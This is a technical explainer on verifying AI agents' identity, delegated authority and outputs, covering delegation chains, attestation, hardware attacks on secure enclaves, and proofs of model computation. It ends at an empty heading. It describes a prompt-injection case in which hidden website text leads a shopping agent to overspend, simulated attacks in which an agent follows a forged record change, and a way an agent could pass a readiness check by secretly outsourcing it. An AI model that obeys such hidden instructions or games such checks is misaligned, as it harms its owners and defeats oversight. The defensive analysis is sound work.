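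Signed web requests serve a narrower purpose, which is to show which company or product sent each request. Websites now recognise automated visitors mostly by their network address or by the name they give, which anyone can fake. In October 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, approved the charter for a working group on signed requests, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The charter covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and AI agents that use websites on people's behalf.

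The group will not authenticate the end user behind an agent. It will not deal with content meant for machines, such as programming interfaces and connections between agents, or with protocols other than HTTP, the protocol of the web. It also excludes non-cryptographic methods, a vocabulary for what bots intend, reputation scores for particular bots, and ways to distinguish non-participating bots from visitors that aren't bots. A signed request could therefore show the flour supplier's website that a certain company's shopping agent is visiting, but not which bakery sent the agent. If the supplier takes orders through a programming interface instead, the group's standard won't cover them.

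### A delegation chain for one order of flour

An agent needs its owner's permission to spend money, which none of these identifiers provides. The owner has to grant it through a delegation chain, a series of signed statements that lead from a person to an action.

For the bakery, the chain begins with the owner's credential, a statement signed by the bakery's bank that a particular public key belongs to the owner. The owner uses the matching private key to sign a grant that allows whoever holds the agent's key to order flour from this supplier, for up to 500 euros in total, until 30 June. The agent then uses its own key to sign order number 81, which requests twelve sacks of flour for 420 euros and identifies the grant by its digest.

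The supplier's software makes the following checks:

1. The owner's credential has a valid signature from a bank the supplier trusts, and it has not expired.
2. The grant has a valid signature from the key in that credential.
3. The order has a valid signature from the key that the grant names. An agent that has merely copied somebody else's grant fails here.
4. The order fits the grant. It is for flour, from this supplier, before 30 June, and together with earlier orders it comes to no more than 500 euros.
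5. Order number 81 has not come in before.
6. Nobody has revoked the credential or the grant.

If any check fails, the supplier refuses the order. The first three checks have to form a chain, because each document supplies the key for checking the next. If the supplier took the owner's key from the grant itself, anyone could write a grant and include their own key.

Naming the supplier in the grant keeps the agent from shopping elsewhere and lets that supplier enforce the spending limit. Suppose the grant said only "flour, up to 500 euros in total" and the agent sent a 420-euro order to each of three suppliers. Each would see an order within the limit, but the bakery would owe 1,260 euros. A single named supplier can keep the running total. The alternative is for a central service, such as the bank, to count every order, but that service would then learn about all of them.

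Industry groups are working on common formats for such grants. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF* describes one that delegates authority through credentials with an explicit scope. In its example, a person lets a travel agent program search for and book flights but not change payment methods.

After all six checks, the supplier knows that the owner allowed orders like this one, but not that the owner approved order 81.

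### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents. Suppose the bakery's agent uses a second agent to buy rye flour and signs a grant for it: up to 200 euros, from the same supplier, until 15 June. The supplier now has to check this grant too, and make sure that the first agent has not given away more authority than it had. *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), an individual proposal submitted to the IETF, requires each further delegation to stay within the authority granted by the one before.

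A grant can be treated as the set of orders it permits. Let S₁ be the set permitted by the owner's grant and S₂ the set permitted by the agent's grant to the sub-agent. The rule is

S₂ ⊆ S₁

Here it holds, since every rye order up to 200 euros before 15 June is also a flour order up to 500 euros before 30 June. The supplier can get the same protection without comparing the grants, by accepting an order x only if every grant in the chain permits it:

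x ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Each extra grant can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. If the first agent writes "up to 5,000 euros" into the second grant, an order for 600 euros still fails because the owner's grant does not permit it.

Limits on total spending need more care, because several grants can each be narrower than the owner's and still exceed it together. For example, the first agent could give ten sub-agents 200 euros each, which would let them spend 2,000 euros in total. The supplier therefore has to count every order against the owner's 500 euros, whichever sub-agent signed it.

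Current standards don't handle chains of delegation well. OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to let one app act on a user's account in another, works for a single step of delegation. A newer kind of OAuth token names the user and the agent separately, so a service can at least see that an agent was acting for somebody. But as of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service verify a longer chain back to a person. Services also have no common vocabulary for permissions. If the owner's grant lists "baking supplies" and the sub-agent's lists "flour, yeast and hand mixers", software can't reliably tell whether the second is narrower.

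### Taking authority back

The owner may want to revoke the agent's grant after changing suppliers or finding that somebody has stolen the agent's key. In Beyer's architecture, whoever issued a grant can revoke it, which also invalidates every later grant in the chain. So when the owner revokes the agent's grant, the sub-agent's grant becomes invalid too, even if the owner doesn't know the sub-agent exists.

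Beyer does not specify how the supplier finds out that a grant has been revoked, which is the harder part. The supplier could check with a revocation server before accepting each order. The answer would be up to date, but the server's operator would see every order, and if the server went down, the supplier would have to stop selling or risk accepting a revoked grant. The supplier could instead download a list of revoked grants once an hour. If the owner revokes a grant at 9:00 and the next download is at 9:30, an order at 9:10 still goes through. Alternatively, the owner's software could issue grants that last only a few minutes and renew them automatically until the owner wants to revoke them. This works only while the software is online.

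In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, each organisation keeps its own revocation list. They did not measure how long it takes to recover from a stolen key. Otsuka and colleagues describe a way to make theft less useful. A vault holds the credentials, and the agent has only a reference to them. The vault either makes the call itself or gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call, and the owner can cancel the reference at any time.

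Whatever the method, the expiry date limits the damage if the supplier never learns of a revocation. For the bakery, the risk ends on 30 June. Revocation cannot recall flour already shipped, so it matters whether the grant was valid at the time of the order. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes that the record of each action include the status the checker saw at that moment.

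### What different schemes prove about the person

A delegation chain that leads back to a person may prove little about them. It can show that the person exists, that they granted authority, or that they approved a specific action. Four approaches differ in how much of this they prove.

South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation in 2025. According to Nguyen and Husain's summary, it adds to OAuth 2.0 and the login standard built on it. The user limits what the agent may do and can withdraw permission later, and others can trace who is accountable. The proposal deals mainly with the grant of permission. How much the supplier learns about the person depends on how carefully the login provider checked their identity, and a fraudster with fifty accounts at a careless provider could issue fifty valid grants.

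World's AgentKit starts from the person instead. Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for agents, describes how it uses AgentKit to check for a person behind an agent. Someone whose eyes an Orb has scanned adds a cryptocurrency wallet's address once to a public register on World's blockchain. Before each session, the agent uses the wallet's private key to sign a message containing the web address it wants to reach, a one-time number and a short expiry time. Browserbase checks the message, works out from the signature which wallet signed it, and looks for that wallet in the register. If the wallet is there, the agent gets a browser that bot-protection services recognise; otherwise it gets an ordinary browser and no error message.

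This shows that a real person once registered the wallet, without revealing who. It doesn't set a spending limit or specify a supplier. Any agent that signs with the wallet's key passes, so the person has in effect lent the agent their proof of being human. Browserbase also checks only at the start of a session. In October 2026, World launched tools for banks that combine checks for a live person with verification of AI agents, as Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

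Zagarella's August 2026 draft, also an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted, is for cases where someone may need to find the responsible person years later. It defines the Verified Human Root Attestation, a signed statement in which an issuer states that it biometrically confirmed an identified person was live and present when a particular delegation chain began. The statement contains a reference to the person's identity, the time of the check, a one-time number that ties it to this chain, and an address for checking whether anyone has revoked it. It contains no biometric data. A company can also require several people, such as two of its three directors, to each pass a separate check.

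Every later grant must keep a reference to this statement, so a sub-agent cannot drop it. The supplier follows the reference and checks the signature and the one-time number. It also confirms that the biometric check was recent enough when the chain began and that nobody has revoked the statement. If any check fails, the supplier must refuse the order. The supplier learns that a person is accountable for the order but not the person's name, which only authorised parties can obtain under agreed rules.

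The check takes place when the chain begins. If the owner looks into a camera in January and signs a six-month grant, an order in June still relies on the January check. The check is close to the owner's approval of an order only if the owner creates a new chain for that order alone. It also does not limit how many chains one person can start, so it would not stop one person from repeatedly claiming the supplier's free sacks of flour.

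Payment companies record what a buyer wanted because they have to settle disputes about purchases. According to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent puts the buyer's verified identity, the instructions the buyer gave the agent, and the resulting transaction into one tamper-resistant record. It works with Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and the buyer has to pass a biometric step before the agent can complete a purchase. The record shows that the buyer approved a particular purchase only if the instructions were specific enough. An instruction to "buy twelve sacks from this supplier for 420 euros" approves order 81, while "buy flour for up to 500 euros this month" only permits it.

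| Scheme | Does a person exist? | Did this person grant authority? | Did this person approve this action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | As far as the login provider checked | Yes, within stated limits | No |
| AgentKit | Yes, and the person is unique but anonymous | Only to use the wallet's key as proof of a person | No |
| Verified Human Root | Yes, identified and present when the chain began | Yes, together with the signed chain | Only if the chain covers just that action |
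| Verifiable Intent | Yes, after identity and biometric checks | Yes, in the recorded instructions | Only if the instructions describe that purchase |

AgentKit is the best of the four for the free sacks because it can count people. It would be a poor choice for a large order on credit, because the supplier would have nobody to pursue if the bill went unpaid.

In the United States, NIST has begun work on agent identity. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper that names five areas: authenticating agents, authorising each action, making it hard to deny an action later, controlling prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads), and governance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of NIST, launched an initiative on agent standards the same month. Otsuka and colleagues considered the NCCoE's paper conceptually sound,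 but as of April it offered companies no guidance on implementation. Kurtz and Krawiecka see the NCCoE's project as a sign that authoritative US standards are on the way.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Most of these proposals have no published test results. Nguyen and Husain's November 2026 simulation is useful because it adds protections one at a time and measures how many attacks each one stops.

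In this design, each organisation runs its own certificate authority and vouches only for its own agents. Partners exchange public keys in advance, and there is no central authority. Software outside the AI model checks every request. It verifies the agent's key, then its certificate, and then compares the agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version. Finally, it applies fixed rules whenever the agent reads or writes data, such as allowing one organisation to read another's records but not change them. The software also keeps a signed log.

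The simulated network had eight organisations, each with five agents that did the work of university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The attacks involved two of these. Nguyen and Husain wrote 14 attacks in five wordings each and ran every wording three times on each of five AI models, for 75 trials per attack. A panel of five AI models judged whether each attack had failed. With no protection, 43% of attacks failed, because the agent's model refused or did not carry them out. With all checks on, 84% failed.

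| Attack | Failed with no checks | Failed with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Agent presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's own instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone resubmits a transaction that has already gone through | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
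| Hidden instructions in a document mislead the agent | 51% | 52% |
| Agent combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

In one run, an organisation told another to mark a student as graduated. Without checks, the second organisation's agent saved the change and reported that it had done so. With the checks on, the software blocked the change.

The checks made little difference to legitimate work. Agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to answer.

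The results for individual attacks are more informative than the 84% average, which weights all 14 attacks equally. The full set of checks stops eight of them every time, so a different selection of attacks would have produced a different average. For three attacks, including the expired certificate and the altered instructions, Nguyen and Husain tested only with no checks and with the check that should stop the attack, and filled in the other values. Without those three attacks, the rise is from 40% to 80%. Results for attacks that no check addresses still varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, so small differences mean little.

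The agents also ran on models that were small or old by late 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models might refuse more attacks on their own, which would change the first column more than the 100% entries in the second, since those entries depend on ordinary code.

The whole network ran inside one program, so no request crossed a real network. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released for actual use, the machine running the agent reports which model the agent uses. Whoever controls that machine can make it send a false report, which is why others seek evidence from hardware.

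### What AgentDID measured

In an evaluation from April 2026, Xu and colleagues measured speed and cost by registering agents on an Ethereum test network 100 times in a row. Registration took 15.37 seconds on average, and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network at the previous year's average prices. A company with a few hundred long-lived agents could easily afford that, but the time and cost are high for agents that exist for only one task.

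When two agents meet, a full check takes about 13.5 seconds. The identity check takes roughly half that time. One agent sends a one-time number, and the other returns its credentials with a signature over that number. The first agent then looks up the other's keys on the blockchain and verifies the credentials and signature. Most of the remaining time goes on a small test task, such as summarising a text, computing its digest and reporting the date, to show that the agent and its tools are working. Finally, both agents compute a digest of their conversation and compare the results, which takes less than a second.

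The total time stayed about the same whether one pair of agents or fifty pairs ran at once, and the system completed up to 3.25 checks per second. The agents spend most of the time waiting for the blockchain and for an AI model's answer, so running more pairs at once adds little delay. Fifty pairs is still far fewer than the millions of agents that Xu and colleagues have in mind.

They ran no attacks, but they prove that deceiving an honest checker is infeasible if the signatures and other components are secure. The proof covers less than its wording suggests because it defines readiness by what the checker can see, so an agent that secretly hands the test task to a more capable agent and returns the answer counts as ready. Comparing digests of the conversation shows that both sides have the same record of it, but not what else the agent has read.

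### A misled agent with a valid grant

Text that an agent reads can do more damage than a forged signature. Suppose the supplier's website contains an instruction for purchasing agents, invisible to people, that bakeries must buy premium flour. The owner asked for the cheapest flour, but the agent follows the instruction and orders premium flour for 490 euros. The bank's credential is valid, the owner signed the grant, the agent signed the order with the right key, and 490 euros is within the limit, so all six of the supplier's checks pass.

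Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone else tricks into misusing its real authority. Identity checks helped little in Nguyen and Husain's results, because hidden instructions failed about half the time with or without them. The outcome depended on the model, since two of the five never resisted the instructions and another resisted them 93% of the time.

A narrow grant still limits the loss. A misled agent can waste 500 euros on flour, but it cannot empty the bakery's account or buy phones. A record like the one Mastercard proposes would also help afterwards, since it would show the instruction "cheapest" next to an order for premium flour. Somebody would still have to compare the two, and the flour may already have been used by then. Requiring the owner to approve each order could catch the mistake earlier, as long as the owner doesn't tire of approving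 orders and stop reading them.

### One person with many agents, and people posing as agents

Quartz reports that a World user can register one or many agents under a single World ID. This is sensible, since a baker may want one agent to buy flour and another to do the bookkeeping. But proof that a person stands behind an agent does not show that it is that person's only agent, so a service has to count people rather than agents.

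World demonstrated this by giving away 500 hats, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and completed the orders, but each verified person could get only one hat, however many agents they created. The flour supplier could protect the free sacks in the same way.

Without a limit per person, a few people can appear to be many. World, quoted by Biometric Update, says this happened on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a small number of people deployed many agents to promote particular cryptocurrency tokens and distort measures of engagement. World sells a remedy for this problem and gives no figures, but the tactic is plausible. A limit per person would have made it harder.

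However, renting a person's proof could become easier. In the setup Browserbase describes, the seller can give the buyer a copy of the wallet's key and keep using the original, without handing over a phone or returning for another scan. As with other rented credentials, a limit per person reduces what the buyer gains.

People can also pose as agents. Someone might write a post on a network like Moltbook and let readers believe an agent wrote it, or place an order themselves and blame the agent. World's complaint about Moltbook concerns people who ran too many agents, so it isn't evidence that people wrote the posts themselves. But none of the identifiers described above would prevent people from posing as agents, because an owner with access to the agent's private key can sign anything as the agent with a valid signature.

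A reversed CAPTCHA, with a task no human could finish in time, would not solve this, because a person can let a model complete the task and then type the message themselves. Checking the message itself for a watermark would be better, because a watermark would be evidence that a model produced those words. The person could still have told the model exactly what to write.

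## How to show which software and model produced an output

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which developers posed as their own agents for financial gain. The company that runs an agent for its user, called the host, can also replace the model with a cheaper one, change the instructions, or alter an answer before sending it. When the bakery's agent writes "I compared three suppliers", the words pass through the host's computers before anyone else sees them.

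Better evidence must come from something the host doesn't control. A chip can sign a record of the software it runs. A mathematical proof can show that a particular model computed an answer. Statistical tests can compare a service's answers with those of the stated model. A third party can take part in the agent's web connections and sign a record of them.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is evidence, signed by hardware, of what software a distant machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the IETF as RFC 9334, defines the roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier examines that evidence, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. An endorser, usually the hardware's maker, confirms to the verifier that the device is genuine, and a reference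 value provider, often the software's publisher, gives the verifier the digests of approved software.

Suppose the flour supplier gives credit only to customers whose agents run an unmodified release of a certain purchasing program. The check could work like this:

1. The verifier sends the agent's server a fresh random number, n.
2. A protected part of the server computes m, a digest of the software that the server has loaded. Engineers call m the measurement.
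3. The chip signs n and m together with a private key, k, that should never leave it. The server returns the result with a certificate from the chip maker for the matching public key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that n is the number it just sent, and looks for m among the reference values.
5. The supplier's software receives the verifier's result and applies the supplier's own rules, such as "attested agents get 30 days to pay".

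The evidence in step 3 has the form

(n, m, Sign(k, n ‖ m))

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. Without the signature, the host could make up any measurement. Without n, it could collect a signed measurement on Monday, install different software on Tuesday, and send Monday's evidence again. Without the reference values, it could run anything it liked and report the digest truthfully.

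The software that does the measuring could itself be false, so machines measure in layers, with each layer measuring the next before it runs. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the system's core before launching it. No layer can change the record about itself. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to trust the maker's claims about that layer.

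| Step | What the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|
| Fresh number | The verifier picks numbers that nobody can predict |
| Measurement | The first layer of code is sound, and so is each layer that measures another |
| Signature | The chip maker certified only genuine keys and designed a chip that keeps them secret |
| Comparison | The publisher listed digests of software that works as described, and the verifier applied the list honestly |
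| Decision | The supplier's own rules ask for the right things |

Attestation depends most on the chip maker, because a false certificate or a leaked key would make every other step useless. It also depends on the software's publisher, which is easier to overlook. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and a matching digest shows only that the software is on someone's approved list. An attestation is still valid if the approved release has a bug that doubles every order.

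The measurement also leaves out much of what determines an agent's behaviour. It can cover the program, the instructions and a file of model weights if they are on the machine when the measurement is taken, but not a web page that the agent reads an hour later. If hidden text on that page persuaded the agent to buy premium flour, the agent would still pass attestation, because its software hasn't changed. Many agents also send each prompt over the internet to a model company instead of running a model on their own server. Attesting the agent's server then covers only the code that writes the prompts and handles the answers.

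### Attacks on confidential-computing hardware

Confidential computing means running software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest of the machine. Intel has two kinds, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one real server). AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has one for the graphics processors that run AI models. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory so that even the server's owner should see only scrambled data. The same hardware supplies the attestation evidence.

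Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, trace the recent attacks to a design trade-off. Intel's earlier SGX chips for PCs could encrypt 512 MB of memory. Servers needed up to 1 TB, and the makers gave up some protection to support it. Encryption became deterministic, so the same data always produces the same scrambled text and an observer can recognise repeats. The server chips also lost protection against replay, in which an attacker substitutes old encrypted data for new.

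Chuang and colleagues' attack, TEE.fail, exploits the deterministic encryption. The attacker must control the server's operating system and attach a device between the processor and the memory. Researchers had previously estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but this team built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

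The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every current update. They could then use the key to sign a report about any software on any computer, with no TEE involved. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting evidence from a different computer, while the AI workload ran without protection. A dishonest host could do the same to claim that it was running a particular model in a protected environment.

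De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues' *DDRop* (September 2026) describes an attack that relies on the missing protection against replay. They built a device from $159 worth of parts that drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and Intel's software then issued a valid report for it. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, could only observe data, while DDRop can interfere with it.

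Two attacks in 2026 needed no physical access. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April. It exploits the way AMD's processors route memory traffic as they start up, and it worked every time. *Mior* (2026) presents another attack on the same routing, in which a malicious host can read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports.

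| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical, on servers with older DDR4 memory | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical, on servers with DDR4 memory | Secrecy, including that of Intel SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Secrecy, including that of current Intel attestation keys |
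| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (September 2026) | One short physical visit, plus control of the host's software | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD, and attestation on Intel TDX |
| Mior (September 2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |

Intel and AMD said the physical attacks of 2025 were outside the protection their products offer. Intel (2025) took this position on WireTap and Battering RAM, citing the limits of its memory encryption, and did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept the same position for the newer attack. AMD planned no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).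 Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

Intel recommended a stronger integrity setting on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. However, in DDRop, De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this setting protects other customers' virtual machines from tampering but still lets an attacker forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. That forgery is what matters to the flour supplier, who is worried about a host lying about its own software.

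The makers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers in a guarded data centre and wants protection from other tenants. It helps much less when a relying party doesn't know where the machine is. If a large cloud company runs the agent's server, somebody would have to get past its guards or bribe a technician to cheat over 420 euros' worth of flour. If the agent's operator keeps the server in a back office, the person with a reason to lie also has physical access to it. Fabricked and Mior are harder to excuse, because SEV-SNP is supposed to resist a host running malicious software.

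Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. Intel tells relying parties to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners identify their machines by certificate. Both remedies help, but they again require trust in the company that runs the building, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary.

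Even when the hardware works, the supplier may be connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts web traffic. An attacker can let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

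### Proving the model's computation

A zero-knowledge proof can do without trusted hardware. The model's owner first publishes C = H(W), a digest of the model's weights, W. For an input x and an output y, the owner then proves this statement:

"I know weights W such that H(W) = C and y = f(W, x, r)."

Here f is the model's calculation, and r is the random number used to choose between possible next words. W is the witness in the cryptographic sense, and the supplier learns only that the model with digest C produced y from x.

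To make the proof, software rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of additions and multiplications, then proves that every step has the right result. The supplier can check the proof much faster than it could run the model. However, if the host can choose r freely, it can try many values and prove only the answer it prefers. One remedy is to derive r from a number the supplier sends.

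The difficulty is the amount of extra computation. Grigor and colleagues put the overhead at roughly 100 to 10,000 times the original computation, so an answer that takes two seconds would need between three minutes and five and a half hours. They report a measured time of about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, a network of 61,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 130,000 times as large.

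They conclude that optimised systems reach only small or medium-sized models, comparable to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That limit is too low, since in 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that proves a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That delay might be acceptable for a loan decision, but it is far too long for an agent that calls its model fifty times to place one order. Making the proof also requires the model's weights, so only the company that owns a closed model can prove its runs.

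Several parties can also run the same computation and compare answers. This works if most of them are honest, but it multiplies the amount of computation by the number of parties and requires a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. In a variant that needs less computation, one party runs the program and others repeat the run only if somebody objects. Grigor and colleagues consider both versions practical for small programs but unsuitable for large language models.

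### Testing whether a service uses the stated model

Statistical tests check the model without access to the service's internals. A checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the stated model, then compares the answers. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer a prompt differently each time, and the checker has to compare many answers.

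If the checker suspects a particular substitute and can run both models, each word of an answer is evidence. Let P(t) be the probability that the stated model gives to the next piece of text t, and Q(t) the probability that the suspected substitute gives to it. The checker adds up

L = Σ log(P(t) / Q(t))

over the whole answer. A large positive L favours the stated model, and a large negative L favours the substitute. Suppose the models are so alike that, when the stated model is the real source, each piece adds only 0.02 on average. After 500 pieces L is about 10, which multiplies the odds in favour of the stated model by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Small differences between models therefore become visible fairly quickly, as long as the checker knows the settings that the service used.

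Usually the checker doesn't know what the substitute might be. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared samples of text directly. They tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's openly available Llama models and found that 11 gave answers with a different distribution from those produced by the published weights. A difference isn't proof of fraud, since a service may have compressed the model to save money or changed a setting.

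These tests cost little to run and need no cooperation from the host, but they give little evidence about any single answer. If a host uses a substitute model for 1% of requests, a checker who sends 50 test requests has only about a 40% chance of getting even one substituted answer. A host that recognises the test prompts can send those to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one. The checker also needs a trustworthy copy of the model for comparison, which is easy to get if the weights are public and impossible if the model is closed, unless its owner helps.

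### Notarised web sessions

Most agents reach their model, and nearly everything else, through encrypted web connections. A record of such a connection usually isn't good evidence of what the server sent, because both ends share the same secret keys once the connection is open. The agent's host could use those keys to encrypt a false answer exactly as the server would have.

A notarised session, which Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, prevents this by dividing the client's part of the keys:

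1. The host and an independent notary open a connection to the server together, using secure multiparty computation. Neither has enough of the keys to complete the session alone.
2. The server answers as usual and needs no changes. Only the host can read the answer.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the encrypted conversation, which fixes its content without showing it to the notary.
4. The host gives the supplier the parts it wants to reveal. The supplier checks them against the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

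The host can keep its password for the model service and any private instructions out of the evidence. But the supplier can't judge what the host leaves out, which might include an instruction to prefer the owner's cousin.

The method depends on trusting the notary and the server. A notary that conspired with the host could sign a conversation that never took place. Grigor and colleagues suggest dividing the notary's role among independent organisations or running it inside a TEE. A simpler method, the TEE proxy, passes the traffic through a TEE that signs a record of it. This is faster, but the proxy handles the text unencrypted, so a compromised TEE exposes passwords as well as allowing forgeries. Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data, such as market prices.

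A notarised session with a model company shows that the company's server returned a certain answer to a request for a certain model. It doesn't show which weights the company used. If the supplier doubted that the company had run the requested model, it would still need a statistical test or a zero-knowledge proof.

### The VET framework

VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) combines proofs of this kind to cover an agent with several parts. Grigor and colleagues describe an agent as a language model, called the core, and a set of tools, such as a price service. An execution trace records what the model wrote, which tools it called, and what they returned at each step. An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace of the declared agent, either as text or as a request to a tool.

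The agent's declaration is its Agent Identity Document (AID), which describes the model and each tool and provides the information needed to check their proofs. The sample AID for a trading agent lists the model version and the web address where the agent reaches it. It also includes digests of two small programs, one that turns the agent's text into a web request and one that extracts the answer, along with the notary's public key and protocol version. A price service has a separate entry with a different method of proof.

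The agent's identifier is a digest of the whole document:

ID = H(AID)

Changing the model, a tool or the notary therefore changes the identifier, much as a model update does in the design Otsuka and colleagues describe.

#### What the composition theorem establishes

Each method of proof resists some attackers and not others. The composition theorem covers what happens when an agent uses several methods together. It assumes that each part's proof accepts every honest run and that certain attackers have only a negligible chance of forging it. The combined proof then also accepts every honest run, and it resists the attackers that *all* the parts can resist:

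Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tool n)

where Adv is the set of attackers that a proof can withstand.

Suppose the supplier's software accepts an output that the agent never produced. The software has already checked that the steps fit together, so that the model received what each tool returned. At least one step must therefore be false and yet have a valid proof. That proof would be a forgery, which the theorem assumed to be infeasible. The chance of forgery grows with the number of steps but remains tiny. If each proof has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being forged, the chance of at least one forgery among a thousand proofs is at most about 2⁻⁹⁰.

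Suppose the bakery's agent uses a notarised session for its model and a TEE proxy for suppliers' prices. A host with physical access to the proxy might break it with an attack like DDRop and feed the model false prices. The notarised session would still correctly record the model's answer to those prices. The combined proof is therefore secure only against hosts that can't break the proxy, however good the proof for the model is.

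#### Measured overheads

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for five models, using 500-byte prompts and 1 kB answers. Each multiple is the notarised time divided by the time for a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
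| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

They say a notarised message typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. This is right for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceed that limit. Averaged over a whole conversation, the slowdown is about 2.4 times, since 32 notarised messages took 136 seconds, apparently with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 32 direct calls at 1.8 seconds each would take 58. Running the notary inside a TEE raised the notarised total to 152 seconds.

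The extra delay depends on the length of the conversation and hardly at all on the model. It is between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds for the first message and between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for the 32nd. The delay grows because each request repeats the whole conversation so far, and the notary has to process all of it again. Relative to a direct call, the slowdown is largest for the small Ministral models because their direct calls are so fast.

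Grigor and colleagues reduced the waiting time by opening a new connection for each message while the previous one was still in use. A single long connection had taken 9.8 seconds to set up and could carry only six messages. The new method took 1.5 seconds and reached 32. But their own notary limited each session to 64 kB in each direction, and a public one to 4 kB out and 16 kB back. At 1.5 kB per exchange, the 32nd request contains about 47 kB of conversation, and by around the 45th, a request would no longer fit. An agent that works for hours would have to summarise its earlier messages regularly, as Grigor and colleagues propose, or use a notary with far more capacity.

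They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that attaches proofs to each decision. It gets prices and market sentiment through a TEE proxy and uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to decide what to trade. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average when the model call used a notarised session and 4.2 seconds when it used a TEE proxy. The difference is unimportant for an agent that trades only occasionally, and the notarised session keeps the agent's instructions private.

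#### What a host can still do

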